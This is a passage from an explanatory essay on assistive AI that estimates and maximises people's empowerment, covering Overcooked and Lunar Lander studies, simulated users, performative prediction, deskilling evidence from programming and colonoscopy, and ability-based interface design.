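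Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander. Each person played 45 games with help and 45 without, and the program learned from unaided games at nine landing sites. The players behaved as though the game ran more slowly than it did. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

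The players had to play 45 games in which they mostly failed. They rated their enjoyment of the unaided games at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the assisted ones.

Slow reactions could also explain these results. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would benefit players who understand the game but respond late as well as players with false beliefs about it. The program could therefore infer a false belief when the real cause is delay. Researchers could separate the explanations by pausing the game and asking players to mark where the lander will be one second later. If a player marks the right place but still crashes, correcting their beliefs won't solve the problem.

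## Whether learned models of people hold once an assistant changes the situation

Reddy and colleagues' program learned from games of Lunar Lander that people played without help. The games in which it helped were slower, so the players were no longer in quite the same situation. An assistant that maximises empowerment changes people's surroundings on purpose, and the change may be much larger than a difference in game speed.

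### How an optimiser finds the model's mistakes

Suppose an assistant can rearrange someone's kitchen. It first uses recordings of the person cooking in the current layout to fit a behaviour model, which predicts what a person will do in a given situation. The model predicts well for that layout because it has plenty of data from it.

The assistant then uses the model to estimate the person's empowerment in kitchen arrangements that nobody has cooked in. These situations differ from those in the model's data, which researchers call distribution shift. The model has to extrapolate, so its errors grow.

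Finally, the assistant picks the arrangement with the highest empowerment estimate. This favours arrangements that suit the person, but also those where the model overestimates what the person could do.

For example, suppose the person has 2 bits of empowerment in the current kitchen, and the assistant knows this exactly. Every new arrangement would give them 1.5 bits. The assistant's estimates for the new arrangements have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits.

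| New arrangements considered | Average of the highest estimate (bits) | Assistant rearranges the kitchen | Person's average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 30 | 2.52 | 99% | 0.50 |

The model is right on average, so a test on randomly chosen arrangements would find no bias. But the result for the person gets worse as the assistant considers more arrangements. This worsening depends on the errors being independent across arrangements. If the model made one error that affected every new arrangement equally, such as overestimating the person's reach, the assistant would rearrange the kitchen 16% of the time no matter how many it considered.

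In this example, the model of the person stays fixed, but the assistant still ends up with an inflated estimate of the person's empowerment because it can choose the situation.

### Overcooked since 2019

Much of the evidence comes from the cooking game Overcooked. The first results are now mainly of historical interest because they came from small networks trained separately for each kitchen. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the game and compared ways of training an AI partner for people.

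Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents, so they learned to expect a partner who played as they did. Another agent trained with a model of human behaviour fitted to recordings of people playing together. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games per kitchen, fitted this model to about half, and used the rest to build a second model that stood in for people in simulated tests. Sixty people then each played with one of the agents in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

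The agents trained without people had, in effect, a poor capability model. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot and waited for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one. A planning program had a similar problem because it planned for a partner who moved optimally, and the simulated human partner was much slower.

Two copies of the human model sometimes kept walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck player move at random. The planning program did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when its partner was a slightly different human model. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit the errors that imitation models make outside their data. The simulated cook in the ESR experiments was also an imitation program, so the same warning applies to those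 results.

Later researchers tried to prepare agents for a wider range of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows why variety alone may not be enough. In its example, a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with many partners who all tried to maximise the game's score ignored this preference and ruined the tomato soups by adding onions.

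In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in a ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored higher than an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with varied, suboptimal partners and tested them with 40 people. This training helped, but human-AI teams still generally scored lower than AI-AI teams. The paper attributes this gap to participants' differing experience with Overcooked.

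Training with many partners makes an agent less dependent on any one model of people. But an agent can work well with many partners without estimating what any of them can do, and an assistant needs that estimate to calculate empowerment.

### Mistakes that people repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tried to use less data. They start from a weakness of the Boltzmann choice model, which treats each mistake as independent of the others. In their example, a person walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. The model takes getting to work as the person's goal, so on the fifth day it still predicts the shortest route as confidently as on the first.

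Their alternative applies the Boltzmann rule to whole policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the person's action in every situation:

p(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of the policy)

The model begins with this distribution over policies and updates it as it observes the person. Suppose it initially gives the longer route a 10% chance. If everyone always sticks to one route, observing a single day is enough to predict the rest. The ordinary Boltzmann model would still give the longer route a 10% chance every day.

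Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on the Overcooked recordings that Carroll and colleagues collected. In all three kitchens they tried, the Boltzmann choice model predicted people's moves no better than chance. The new model learned about each person only during a game of less than three minutes, but it predicted moves nearly as well as an imitation model trained on far more data.

The initial distribution requires no recordings of people, so an assistant that changes the situation could calculate it for a new kitchen before anyone cooks there. But it would need to know the person's reward, which was clear in Overcooked and usually isn't elsewhere. An assistant that uses goal-attainment power could calculate a separate distribution for each possible goal, but it would then need to know which goal the person was pursuing before it could learn their habits from their actions.

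There is less evidence that better predictions lead to better help. Agents trained with the new model worked better than agents trained with the Boltzmann choice model, but their partner was a simulated person. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's earlier moves made little difference, even though learning from those moves was the model's main advantage. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest this may be because such agents are hard to train.

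*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change by letting β vary with the state. This could describe someone whose β is 3.3 at a panel of buttons and 460 at an open door. But the assistant would still have to guess β for a kind of situation it had never observed.

### Language models in place of people

Recordings of people are expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to play the person. Before their study with real programmers, Ellis and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B-it play a programmer working on 554 competition problems. At each turn, Gemma accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, using new training programs written by that model.

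The table compares the Llama assistant trained with Empower to the same assistant without training, limited to suggestions of ten tokens.

| Simulated programmer | Problems solved with Empower | Problems solved with untrained assistant | Empower's suggestions accepted | Untrained assistant's suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 17.6% | 6.4% | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Llama | 28.2% | 15.6% | 31.7% | 53.7% |

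The simulated programmer solved more problems with Empower whether it was Gemma or Llama, but the acceptance rates depended on the model. Gemma accepted the two assistants' suggestions about equally often, while Llama clearly accepted more from the untrained assistant.

Real programmers accepted only 8% of Empower's suggestions. This rate isn't directly comparable to the simulated programmer's, because the human study used different problems and a different threshold for when the assistant should stop. The simulated programmer was also told to accept any useful suggestion, however minor, that didn't introduce a bug, so its acceptance rate partly measures how well it followed instructions. A real programmer may ignore a correct suggestion because reading it would interrupt their train of thought.

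The simulated programmer also matched the assistant unusually well, because the assistant had learned to complete programs written by the same language model that simulated the programmer. For real programmers, Ellis and colleagues report preferences, acceptance and deletions, so the evidence that Empower helps people solve more problems comes from the simulations.

Language models can also overrate people when predicting their choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked language models to predict how people would choose between gambles. The predictions were closer to the choices with the highest expected value than to people's actual choices. *Rationality Check!* (2025) reports a related difference in groups, where language models were more cooperative and more alike than people.

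Two studies from 2026 compare simulated users with real ones. In one of them, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers who wanted to change a flight or return a purchase, using the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, show little uncertainty, and quietly adjust when the AI agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the agent succeeded more often than it did with real people.

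The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable language models didn't reliably simulate people more realistically. The real participants were also acting out instructions, so customers with an actual flight to catch might differ from the simulators even more.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether these differences affect the finished assistant. They trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. In a writing study, 283 people preferred the first assistant's responses to those of the original, untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. They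 preferred the second assistant's responses to the original's 58.1% of the time.

The first assistant's training had looked successful because its score from AI judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the simulated user it trained with. With the fine-tuned simulated user, it scored only 72.9. The second assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5 with the same two users, respectively. An assistant can therefore become very good at helping a simulated person without becoming more useful to real people.

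The two studies' results on fine-tuning seem to conflict. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, a simulator fine-tuned on the same kind of chatbot messages scored only 62.0, well below many general-purpose language models. One likely reason is distribution shift, since the messages came from open-ended conversations, which resemble Suh and colleagues' writing tasks more than a customer's detailed instructions about a flight. The simulators also differed in size, and the studies measured different things. A simulator could imitate the average customer poorly and still be vague and difficult enough to train a good assistant.

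### When a prediction changes the behaviour

In the cases so far, the behaviour model has been wrong because the assistant changed the person's surroundings. When the assistant acts on its predictions, it can also change the behaviour it is trying to predict. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for this in 2020.

Suppose someone takes the lift on 30% of their trips and the stairs on the rest. An assistant starts calling the lift in advance, and a waiting lift is tempting. If it were always waiting, the person would take it 80% of the time. Between these extremes, assume that

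share of trips by lift = 30% + 0.5 × share of trips with the lift waiting

Each month, the assistant has the lift waiting for the share of trips on which the person took it the month before. In the first month the lift is waiting for 30% of trips, and the person takes it on 45%. That share rises to 52.5% the next month and 56% the month after. It approaches 60%, where the prediction matches the behaviour and retraining no longer changes the prediction.

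At that point the model is accurate, but only for a person who has this assistant. Without the assistant, they would still take the stairs on 70% of their trips. If the assistant predicts that someone will never use the stairs and locks the stairwell, every later record will match the prediction, even though the person has lost the option of taking them.

Another problem with effective empowerment is that an assistant can raise it by changing how often people use the options they already have. If the choice of route counts as an outcome, a person's effective empowerment is 0.88 bits when they take the lift 30% of the time and 1 bit when they take it half the time. The assistant can bring it to 1 bit by having the lift waiting for 40% of trips, even though the person could already use both routes.

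People adapt to AI partners. In an Overcooked study reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people gradually took over more of the deliveries from their AI partner, while the team's performance stayed about the same. A model fitted to their early games would have underestimated how often they delivered dishes later. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to keep out of the way of an agent that stuck to a particular path. The researchers' human model, which they had used for training, couldn't adapt like this, so an agent trained with it couldn't learn to take advantage of people who did.

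Heitzig and Potham allow for some of this. Their robot's model of people includes how people respond to the robot's past actions, but doesn't assume that they know its policy. This is a sensible way to represent adaptation, but it requires the model to predict how people will respond to a history of help that nobody has yet received.

### Retraining, caution and learning from the actual user

The most direct remedy is to collect new data with the assistant present and refit the model. Carroll and colleagues recommend doing this periodically. Suh and colleagues note that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, and suggest retraining it repeatedly.

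Retraining corrects overestimates better than underestimates. In the kitchen example with ten new arrangements, an average of 1.6 have estimates above 2 bits. If the assistant can measure the person's empowerment after each change, it will try those arrangements, find that they are worse, and return to the original kitchen. But suppose another new arrangement would really give the person 2.5 bits. There is a 16% chance that its estimate is below 2 bits, in which case the assistant never tries it and gets no data to correct the mistake.

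Another remedy is to stay close to situations that the data covers. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from real ones and keeping them short, so that the simulator has less time to drift. An assistant can also subtract a penalty from its estimates for unfamiliar situations. The table shows how this would work in the kitchen, both for the ten worse arrangements and for the one better arrangement.

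| Penalty (bits) | Assistant chooses one of the ten worse arrangements | Assistant chooses the better arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 16% |

A penalty of 1 bit almost eliminates the harmful changes, but it also eliminates most of the helpful ones. For example, the assistant would probably leave the top kitchen shelf where it is even if the person can't reach it. The assistant also needs to know how uncertain its estimates are, but a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations outside its data.

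A model trained on recordings of other people, or of a language model, may not describe the person using the assistant. Fine-tuning the model with that person addresses this problem and can also track how they adapt to the assistant. Carroll and colleagues suggest keeping several models of people and selecting whichever best fits the current partner, which needs less data than training a new model for each person. Neither method shows why the person acts as they do, so an assistant could still mistake a preference for an inability.

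These remedies work better together when the changes are small and easy to undo. An assistant could move one shelf, watch the person cook for a week, and ask whether to move it back. It would get data from just outside the range it already knows, and if it had overrated the person, they would have trouble making a few dinners. The same approach wouldn't suit removing a staircase, because the assistant would get data on how the person managed without it only after making a change that is hard to undo.

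## People who gain and lose skills

A person cooking in a rearranged kitchen may reach for the wrong shelf on Monday and, through practice, the right one by Friday, even though the kitchen has stayed the same. Retraining can update a model of the person's ability only after this change has happened. An assistant deciding whether to help today also needs to predict how its help will affect what the person can do later.

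### A novice with a joystick

Suppose someone is learning to steer a robot arm with a joystick, to fetch one of four objects from a table. At first they get the object they want 30% of the time and otherwise get nothing. Practice can raise this to 90%, and each attempt closes 5% of the remaining gap:

success after n attempts = 90% − 60% × 0.95ⁿ

The assistant doesn't know which object the person wants. It can leave the joystick to them, or it can take over and fetch the glass of water every time. Taking over makes one goal certain and the other three impossible, which gives a goal-attainment power of 0 bits. With z = 2, a novice who succeeds 30% of the time with the joystick has log₂(4 × 0.3²) = −1.47 bits, so taking over scores higher. Leaving them the joystick scores higher only once they succeed more than half the time.

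| Attempt | Chance of success | Power (bits) | Total so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | −1.47 | −1.47 |
| 8 | 48% | −0.11 | −5.70 |
| 19 | 66% | 0.81 | −0.68 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 82% | 1.42 | 24.4 |

An assistant that has a correct model of this learning curve and adds up power over its horizon will take over the joystick if that horizon is 19 attempts or fewer. If the horizon is 20 or more, it leaves the joystick to the person despite the early failures. An assistant with a fixed model takes over at any horizon, because it predicts −1.47 bits on every attempt.

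The reversal point also depends on how the assistant adds up power over time. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives extra weight to moments when people have little power, so early failures count for more. With the formula's weights set to 1 and no discounting, the preference reverses at 25 attempts. Heitzig and Potham's intuition, which they don't prove, is that their robot will teach people useful skills.

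If the person can tell the assistant what to fetch, there is no reversal, because a reliable assistant gives them 2 bits from the first day, while even a fully practised person reaches only 1.70 with the joystick. Taking over therefore scores higher at every horizon, even when the person is an expert. If unused skills fade as fast as they grew, an expert who has let the assistant fetch 22 objects will succeed less than half the time on their own.

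That loss matters if the assistant is sometimes unavailable. In this example, if it is unavailable more than about 9% of the time, a practised person with no help has more power on average than an unpractised person who relies on the assistant. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small risk that it will start acting at random, or even start minimising people's power. This would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it.

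### Getting the learning rate wrong

The novice's learning rate, the share of the remaining gap that each attempt closes, was 5%. At a rate of 10%, the assistant starts letting the person practise when its horizon reaches 11 attempts, and at 2.5% when it reaches 39. Halving the rate therefore roughly doubles the required horizon.

Suppose the assistant looks 30 attempts ahead. If it assumes 2.5% when the true rate is 5%, it takes over, and the person loses about 11 bits in total compared with practising. If it assumes 5% when the true rate is 2.5%, it lets them practise, and they lose about 6 bits in total. The assistant can discover only the second error, because after 30 attempts the person succeeds 62% of the time instead of the predicted 77%. When it takes over, the person never touches the joystick, so it gets no evidence that its assumed rate is wrong.

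An assistant can also learn little from early attempts about how skilled the person will become. Suppose a second novice starts at 30%, can reach only 60%, and closes 10% of the remaining gap with each attempt. After five attempts, the first novice succeeds 44% of the time and the second 42%, and no assistant could detect that difference from a handful of tries. But the preference reverses when the assistant looks 20 attempts ahead for the first novice and 32 for the second. An assistant that looks 25 attempts ahead should therefore let the first novice practise and take over from the second.

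### When help replaces practice

In the joystick example, the person learns only when they steer. Real help is usually partial, and research on motor learning suggests that its effects depend on whether the learner comes to rely on it. The guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in 1984, holds that frequent feedback improves people's performance during practice but can make them perform worse once it stops. Winstein and Schmidt tested this in 1990 with people practising an arm movement. Those who received feedback on about half their attempts did better on a later test without feedback than those who received it every time.

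Physical help can also reduce a person's own effort. In 2008, Wolbrecht and colleagues described a robot that learned how much force stroke patients needed to complete arm movements. When the robot could supply all the force, patients let it do the work. The researchers therefore made its "assist-as-needed" controller gradually reduce the force when errors were small.

A simplified model shows why withdrawal is necessary. Suppose a movement needs one unit of force. After each attempt, the person keeps 95% of their previous force and adds 0.2 times whatever was missing. The robot adds 0.1 times what was missing and keeps a fixed share of its own previous force. After many attempts, the forces settle as follows:

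| Share of its force the robot keeps | Person's force | Robot's force | Force still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 95% | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 80% | 73% | 9% | 18% |
| No robot | 80% | 0% | 20% |

If a robot never reduces its force, the patient relaxes a little after each attempt and the robot makes up the difference, until the robot is doing all the work. The movements are then perfect, so an assistant that judged the patient's ability from them would badly overrate it. Reducing the force keeps the patient working, but the robot then has to allow some error in the movements.

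### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help has a similar effect on mental skills. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Participants had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). This is about 15% of the total, although the paper reports it as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

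The largest gap was in questions about debugging. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and only one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think that resolving errors independently helped people learn. Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
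| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have learned more anyway. Still, the table suggests that a single learning rate for everyone who works with AI would be a poor model. Someone who asks about the code after the assistant writes it ends up with much the same program as someone who doesn't ask, but may learn far more.

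In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the programmer Goedecke questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as many readers concluded. The trial was certainly narrower than that. It covered about an hour with one library, and participants took the quiz straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin note that participants had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that required it. They had also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which probably encouraged some people to delegate. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The trial therefore provides little evidence about beginners, and it measured failure to gain a new skill rather than loss of an existing one.

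### Doctors who stop using AI

Evidence about losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined records of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

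All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But the researchers didn't assign procedures at random. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions that other factors may have influenced the result. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell most in centres that had started with higher rates. Chance alone could produce that pattern, because a centre's detection rate tends to fall after an unusually good period.

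In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
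| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from before AI use to after it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval includes a modest loss but excludes the odds ratio of 0.69 that Budzyń and colleagues estimated.

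Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. The studies also counted different growths. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a lasting effect in that group.

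AI might even improve training. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. An assistant would be wrong to assume either that help always erodes skill or that it never does. It would also be wrong to treat the 39.5% that inexperienced doctors achieved with AI as an estimate of what they could achieve alone.

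### Learning how someone learns

An assistant could treat the person's skill as something that changes with every attempt and plan accordingly. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, do this for people who misunderstand how a robot moves. Their model gives each person an internal model θ, such as a belief about how strongly the robot responds to a command. The belief changes with experience:

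next θ = f(starting θ, everything seen and done so far)

The assistant can't observe the learning rule f or the starting belief, so it has to estimate both. Tian and colleagues fit them to recordings of people learning to control a robot. They assume that people act nearly optimally given their current beliefs. They also simplify the robot's physics and the person's goal enough to calculate what someone with any given belief would do.

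The fitted rule is a neural network, which can represent many kinds of learning but applies only to the task it was trained on. An error in the starting belief carries over into every later prediction. Like Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander program, the method could also misclassify a physical limit, such as a tremor, as a false belief.

In one simulation, a robot and a person jointly steered an object towards one of three trays, only one of which had room. A robot whose model of the person left out learning pushed too weakly to change the person's mind and eventually gave in. A robot that modelled learning pushed harder at first and had to help less later. The right plan depended on how the person learned. In another task, one simulated person learned only from large errors, so the teaching robot never stopped intervening.

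Tian and colleagues also tested teaching with ten people who used hand gestures to steer a robot arm that the researchers had made drift in one direction. The teaching robot first exaggerated the drift, which made it easier to notice. Participants' commands were significantly closer to optimal with teaching than when they practised alone (p = 0.001). Each condition consisted of only three attempts of about a minute, so the result doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

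An assistant can teach and help at the same time. In 2019, Jonathan Bragg and Emma Brunskill proposed "learning-compatible performance support", which aims to keep performance high while the person learns the task or maintains the skill. For the novice with the joystick, this might mean preventing only the mistakes that would break something. The assistant would then need to estimate how much harm each mistake would do and how much the person would learn from making it.

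### People who want the task done

Someone who asks for a glass of water may just be thirsty. An assistant that values the skill they could gain might hand them the arm's joystick and let them fail, because it calculates a gain after 20 attempts. The person has to put up with the failures now, and may never use the arm 20 times. The calculation also leaves out boredom and fatigue.

A shorter horizon would avoid imposing these lessons, but it would also take practice away from people who want to learn. The assistant could ask people whether they want to practise, since a learning curve doesn't include their reasons for learning. Someone moving to a place without the robot has a good reason to practise, but someone who needs the arm for one afternoon doesn't.

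People's immediate choices aren't always a good guide to what they will want later. Some participants who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial said afterwards that they had felt "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to the Trio library. But they said this after a quiz they hadn't chosen to take, and a programmer who needs Trio only once might be right not to learn it. This kind of regret is a reason to offer an optional explanation along with the code.

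Tian and colleagues' simulations show why the offer should be open. The robot in the tray example was designed on the assumption that it knew the best goal, and it changed the person's goal without being told to teach. That was useful when the other trays were full, but the same method could steer someone towards practising a skill they had decided to do without.

The person's own wishes matter less when other people depend on the skill. A patient wants a doctor who can still find growths when the AI is switched off, but doesn't want to be the one the doctor practises on without it. A hospital might require some unaided practice, with a second doctor or the AI checking for anything missed. At home, where a failed attempt wastes only the person's own time, the stronger case is for letting them choose between the joystick and the glass of water each time.

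## Disability, individual differences and the average person

A single learning curve fitted to both novices with the joystick would describe neither of them. Averages cause similar problems in every other part of a capability model, because people who are average in one respect are usually not average in another.

The US Air Force ran into this problem after the Second World War, when it designed cockpits for the average pilot. Hertzberg, Churchill and Daniels (1954), in *Anthropometry Of Flying Personnel*, report 132 body measurements for more than 4,000 people. Daniels took ten of the most important measurements, allowed a margin around each average, and found that none of 4,063 people fell within all ten margins, as *Ability-Based Design* (Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues, 2018) recounts. The 2018 paper adds that crashes declined only when the Air Force introduced adjustable cockpits, but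 it repeats this as an anecdote and gives no figures.

The result is less surprising than it sounds. If 30% of people counted as average on each measurement and the measurements were unrelated, about 110 of 4,063 people would be average on three measurements, and fewer than one on seven. Real body measurements are related (tall people tend to have long arms), so the number should fall more slowly than this, but it still reached zero.

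A capability model might include slip rate, reaction time, planning depth, choice precision and learning rate. Under the same assumptions, only about one person in 400 would be average on all five.

### Two groups and one panel

Suppose people use a panel of buttons to ask a robot for one of 64 household items. Half of the people press accurately but take 3 seconds per press. The other half take 1 second but often hit the wrong button, especially when the buttons are small.

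The panel can show 64 small buttons, so that one press is enough. It can also show eight medium buttons and need two presses, or four large buttons and need three. If any press is wrong, the robot brings the wrong item, takes 10 seconds to return it, and the person starts again. With k presses of t seconds each, the average time to get the right item is

time = [k × t + 10 × (1 − p)] / p

where p is the chance that all k presses are right. The table gives this time for each layout, with the slip rate per press in brackets. The average user takes 2 seconds per press and has a slip rate halfway between those of the two groups.

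| Layout | Slow, accurate group | Fast group with slips | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 buttons, one press | **3.5 s** (4%) | 17.5 s (60%) | 7.6 s (32%) |
| 8 buttons, two presses | 6.7 s (2%) | 7.0 s (16%) | **6.9 s** (9%) |
| 4 buttons, three presses | 9.6 s (1%) | **5.2 s** (5%) | 7.5 s (3%) |

An eight-button panel is best for the average user but not for either group. The slow group would be almost twice as fast with 64 buttons, and the fast group would save about a quarter of its time with four. If the 64 items are equally likely to be wanted, each successful request carries 6 bits, so both groups get about 0.9 bits per second from the eight-button panel. The slow group would get 1.7 with 64 buttons, and the fast group would get 1.2 with four.

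The installed panel has eight buttons. The model predicts 6.9 seconds for it, and the two groups take 6.7 and 7.0. The model's large errors are on panels that nobody has installed, so checking its predictions on the installed panel wouldn't reveal the problem.

Eight buttons would still be a reasonable choice for a panel in a public lobby, where everyone has to share one layout. The average time across both groups is 6.8 seconds, compared with 7.4 for four buttons and 10.5 for 64. But an assistant that works for one person at a time does not need this compromise, since separate layouts reduce the average to 4.4 seconds.

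### From a resource to something a person can do

Giving both groups the same panel gives them the same resource but not the same ability to use it. The economist Amartya Sen built his capability approach on this distinction. It focuses on what people can do and be with their resources, which depends on personal conversion factors, such as strength, eyesight or the ability to read, and social ones, such as roads, public transport and rules about who may go where.

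Conversion factors can depend on one another, so an assistant that estimates the effect of one change at a time can misjudge the effect of several changes together. Suppose a library lends 64 books, but a blind person who doesn't read Braille lives too far away to get there. The person couldn't read any of the books if the library only added audio editions, or if the town only added a bus service. The assistant would calculate a gain of 0 bits for either change, although both together would let the person choose among all 64 books, a gain of 6 bits.

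London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a formal model of what an AI system must do to count as assisting someone. Its basic equation is

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x is the person's resources, s the social conditions, c the person's own characteristics, and f a way of using the resources. The result b describes what the person does and is, which Sen calls functionings. In one example, the characteristic is strong legs, which let the person use a two-storey house as safe shelter. If the person's legs weaken, the same house may no longer be safe.

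The set Q contains all the results a person could reach by choosing among the available resources and ways of using them. In a world without chance, channel capacity depends only on how many distinguishable results Q contains. London and Heidari think enlarging Q can be too weak a benefit, because the new options may be trivial. For example, a smart speaker that lets someone play music without picking up their phone adds to Q but may do little to improve their life.

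They describe two kinds of meaningful benefit. One improves a person's access to basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over their environment, and matters most when it lifts the person above a minimum level. The other improves the best lives open to the person, judged by their own considered values. A life counts among the best if no other available life is at least as good on all of the person's goals and better on some.

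An interaction is permissible only if it leaves the person able to live above the minimum levels and doesn't worsen the best lives open to them. Suppose an assistant replaces someone's four leisure activities with 16 new ones, raising their channel capacity from 2 bits to 4. The change fails the second condition if one of the four was a choir they had built their week around and none of the 16 is as good by their own values. An assistant could also remove hundreds of options and still pass if the person valued none of them.

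This second condition requires knowledge of the person's values. The minimum levels don't, but London and Heidari let them vary with the person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach a level that others can. An assistant that underestimates what a person can do might therefore set the minimum too low as well, and conclude that nothing is missing.

London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and AI developers. They don't intend anyone to turn it into a program that certifies its own compliance, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties with doing so. The model can still help an engineer check an empowerment estimate, because a single number for "ability" doesn't show whether the obstacle is a missing resource, a personal limit or a social condition, and these may call for different kinds of help.

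### Interfaces built from measured ability

Designers of accessible technology have long worked on the panel problem. In an earlier paper, also called *Ability-Based Design*, Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues contrast their approach with universal design, which aims for products that suit as many people as possible. They ask what a particular person can do rather than what everyone can do.

On this view, disability is a mismatch between a person's abilities and the abilities that a system assumes. Wobbrock and colleagues give the example of a public touchscreen with the instruction "just touch the screen". The design assumes that a visitor can raise an arm, extend a finger, see the target, land on it, hold steady and lift off without sliding, although the designer may never have thought of these as assumptions.

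SUPPLE, a program that generates interfaces automatically, measures each user's abilities instead of assuming them. The user first completes pointing, clicking, dragging and list-selection tasks. SUPPLE fits a statistical model of how long that user takes with different kinds of target, then searches for the controls and layout that the model predicts the user can operate fastest.

The results resemble the two-group example. People with muscular dystrophy received small, closely packed targets, which suited slow, short and deliberate movements. People with cerebral palsy received large targets spread over several tabs, which suited fast movements with more errors. SUPPLE used only the measurements, without information about either diagnosis.

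Wobbrock and colleagues report that in a 2008 study of people with motor impairments, participants were 26% faster and 73% more accurate with these interfaces than with the manufacturers' defaults. The interfaces closed more than 60% of the performance gap between people with and without motor impairments. This is much stronger evidence for individual measurement than a simulation could give, because the participants had motor impairments and used layouts generated for them.

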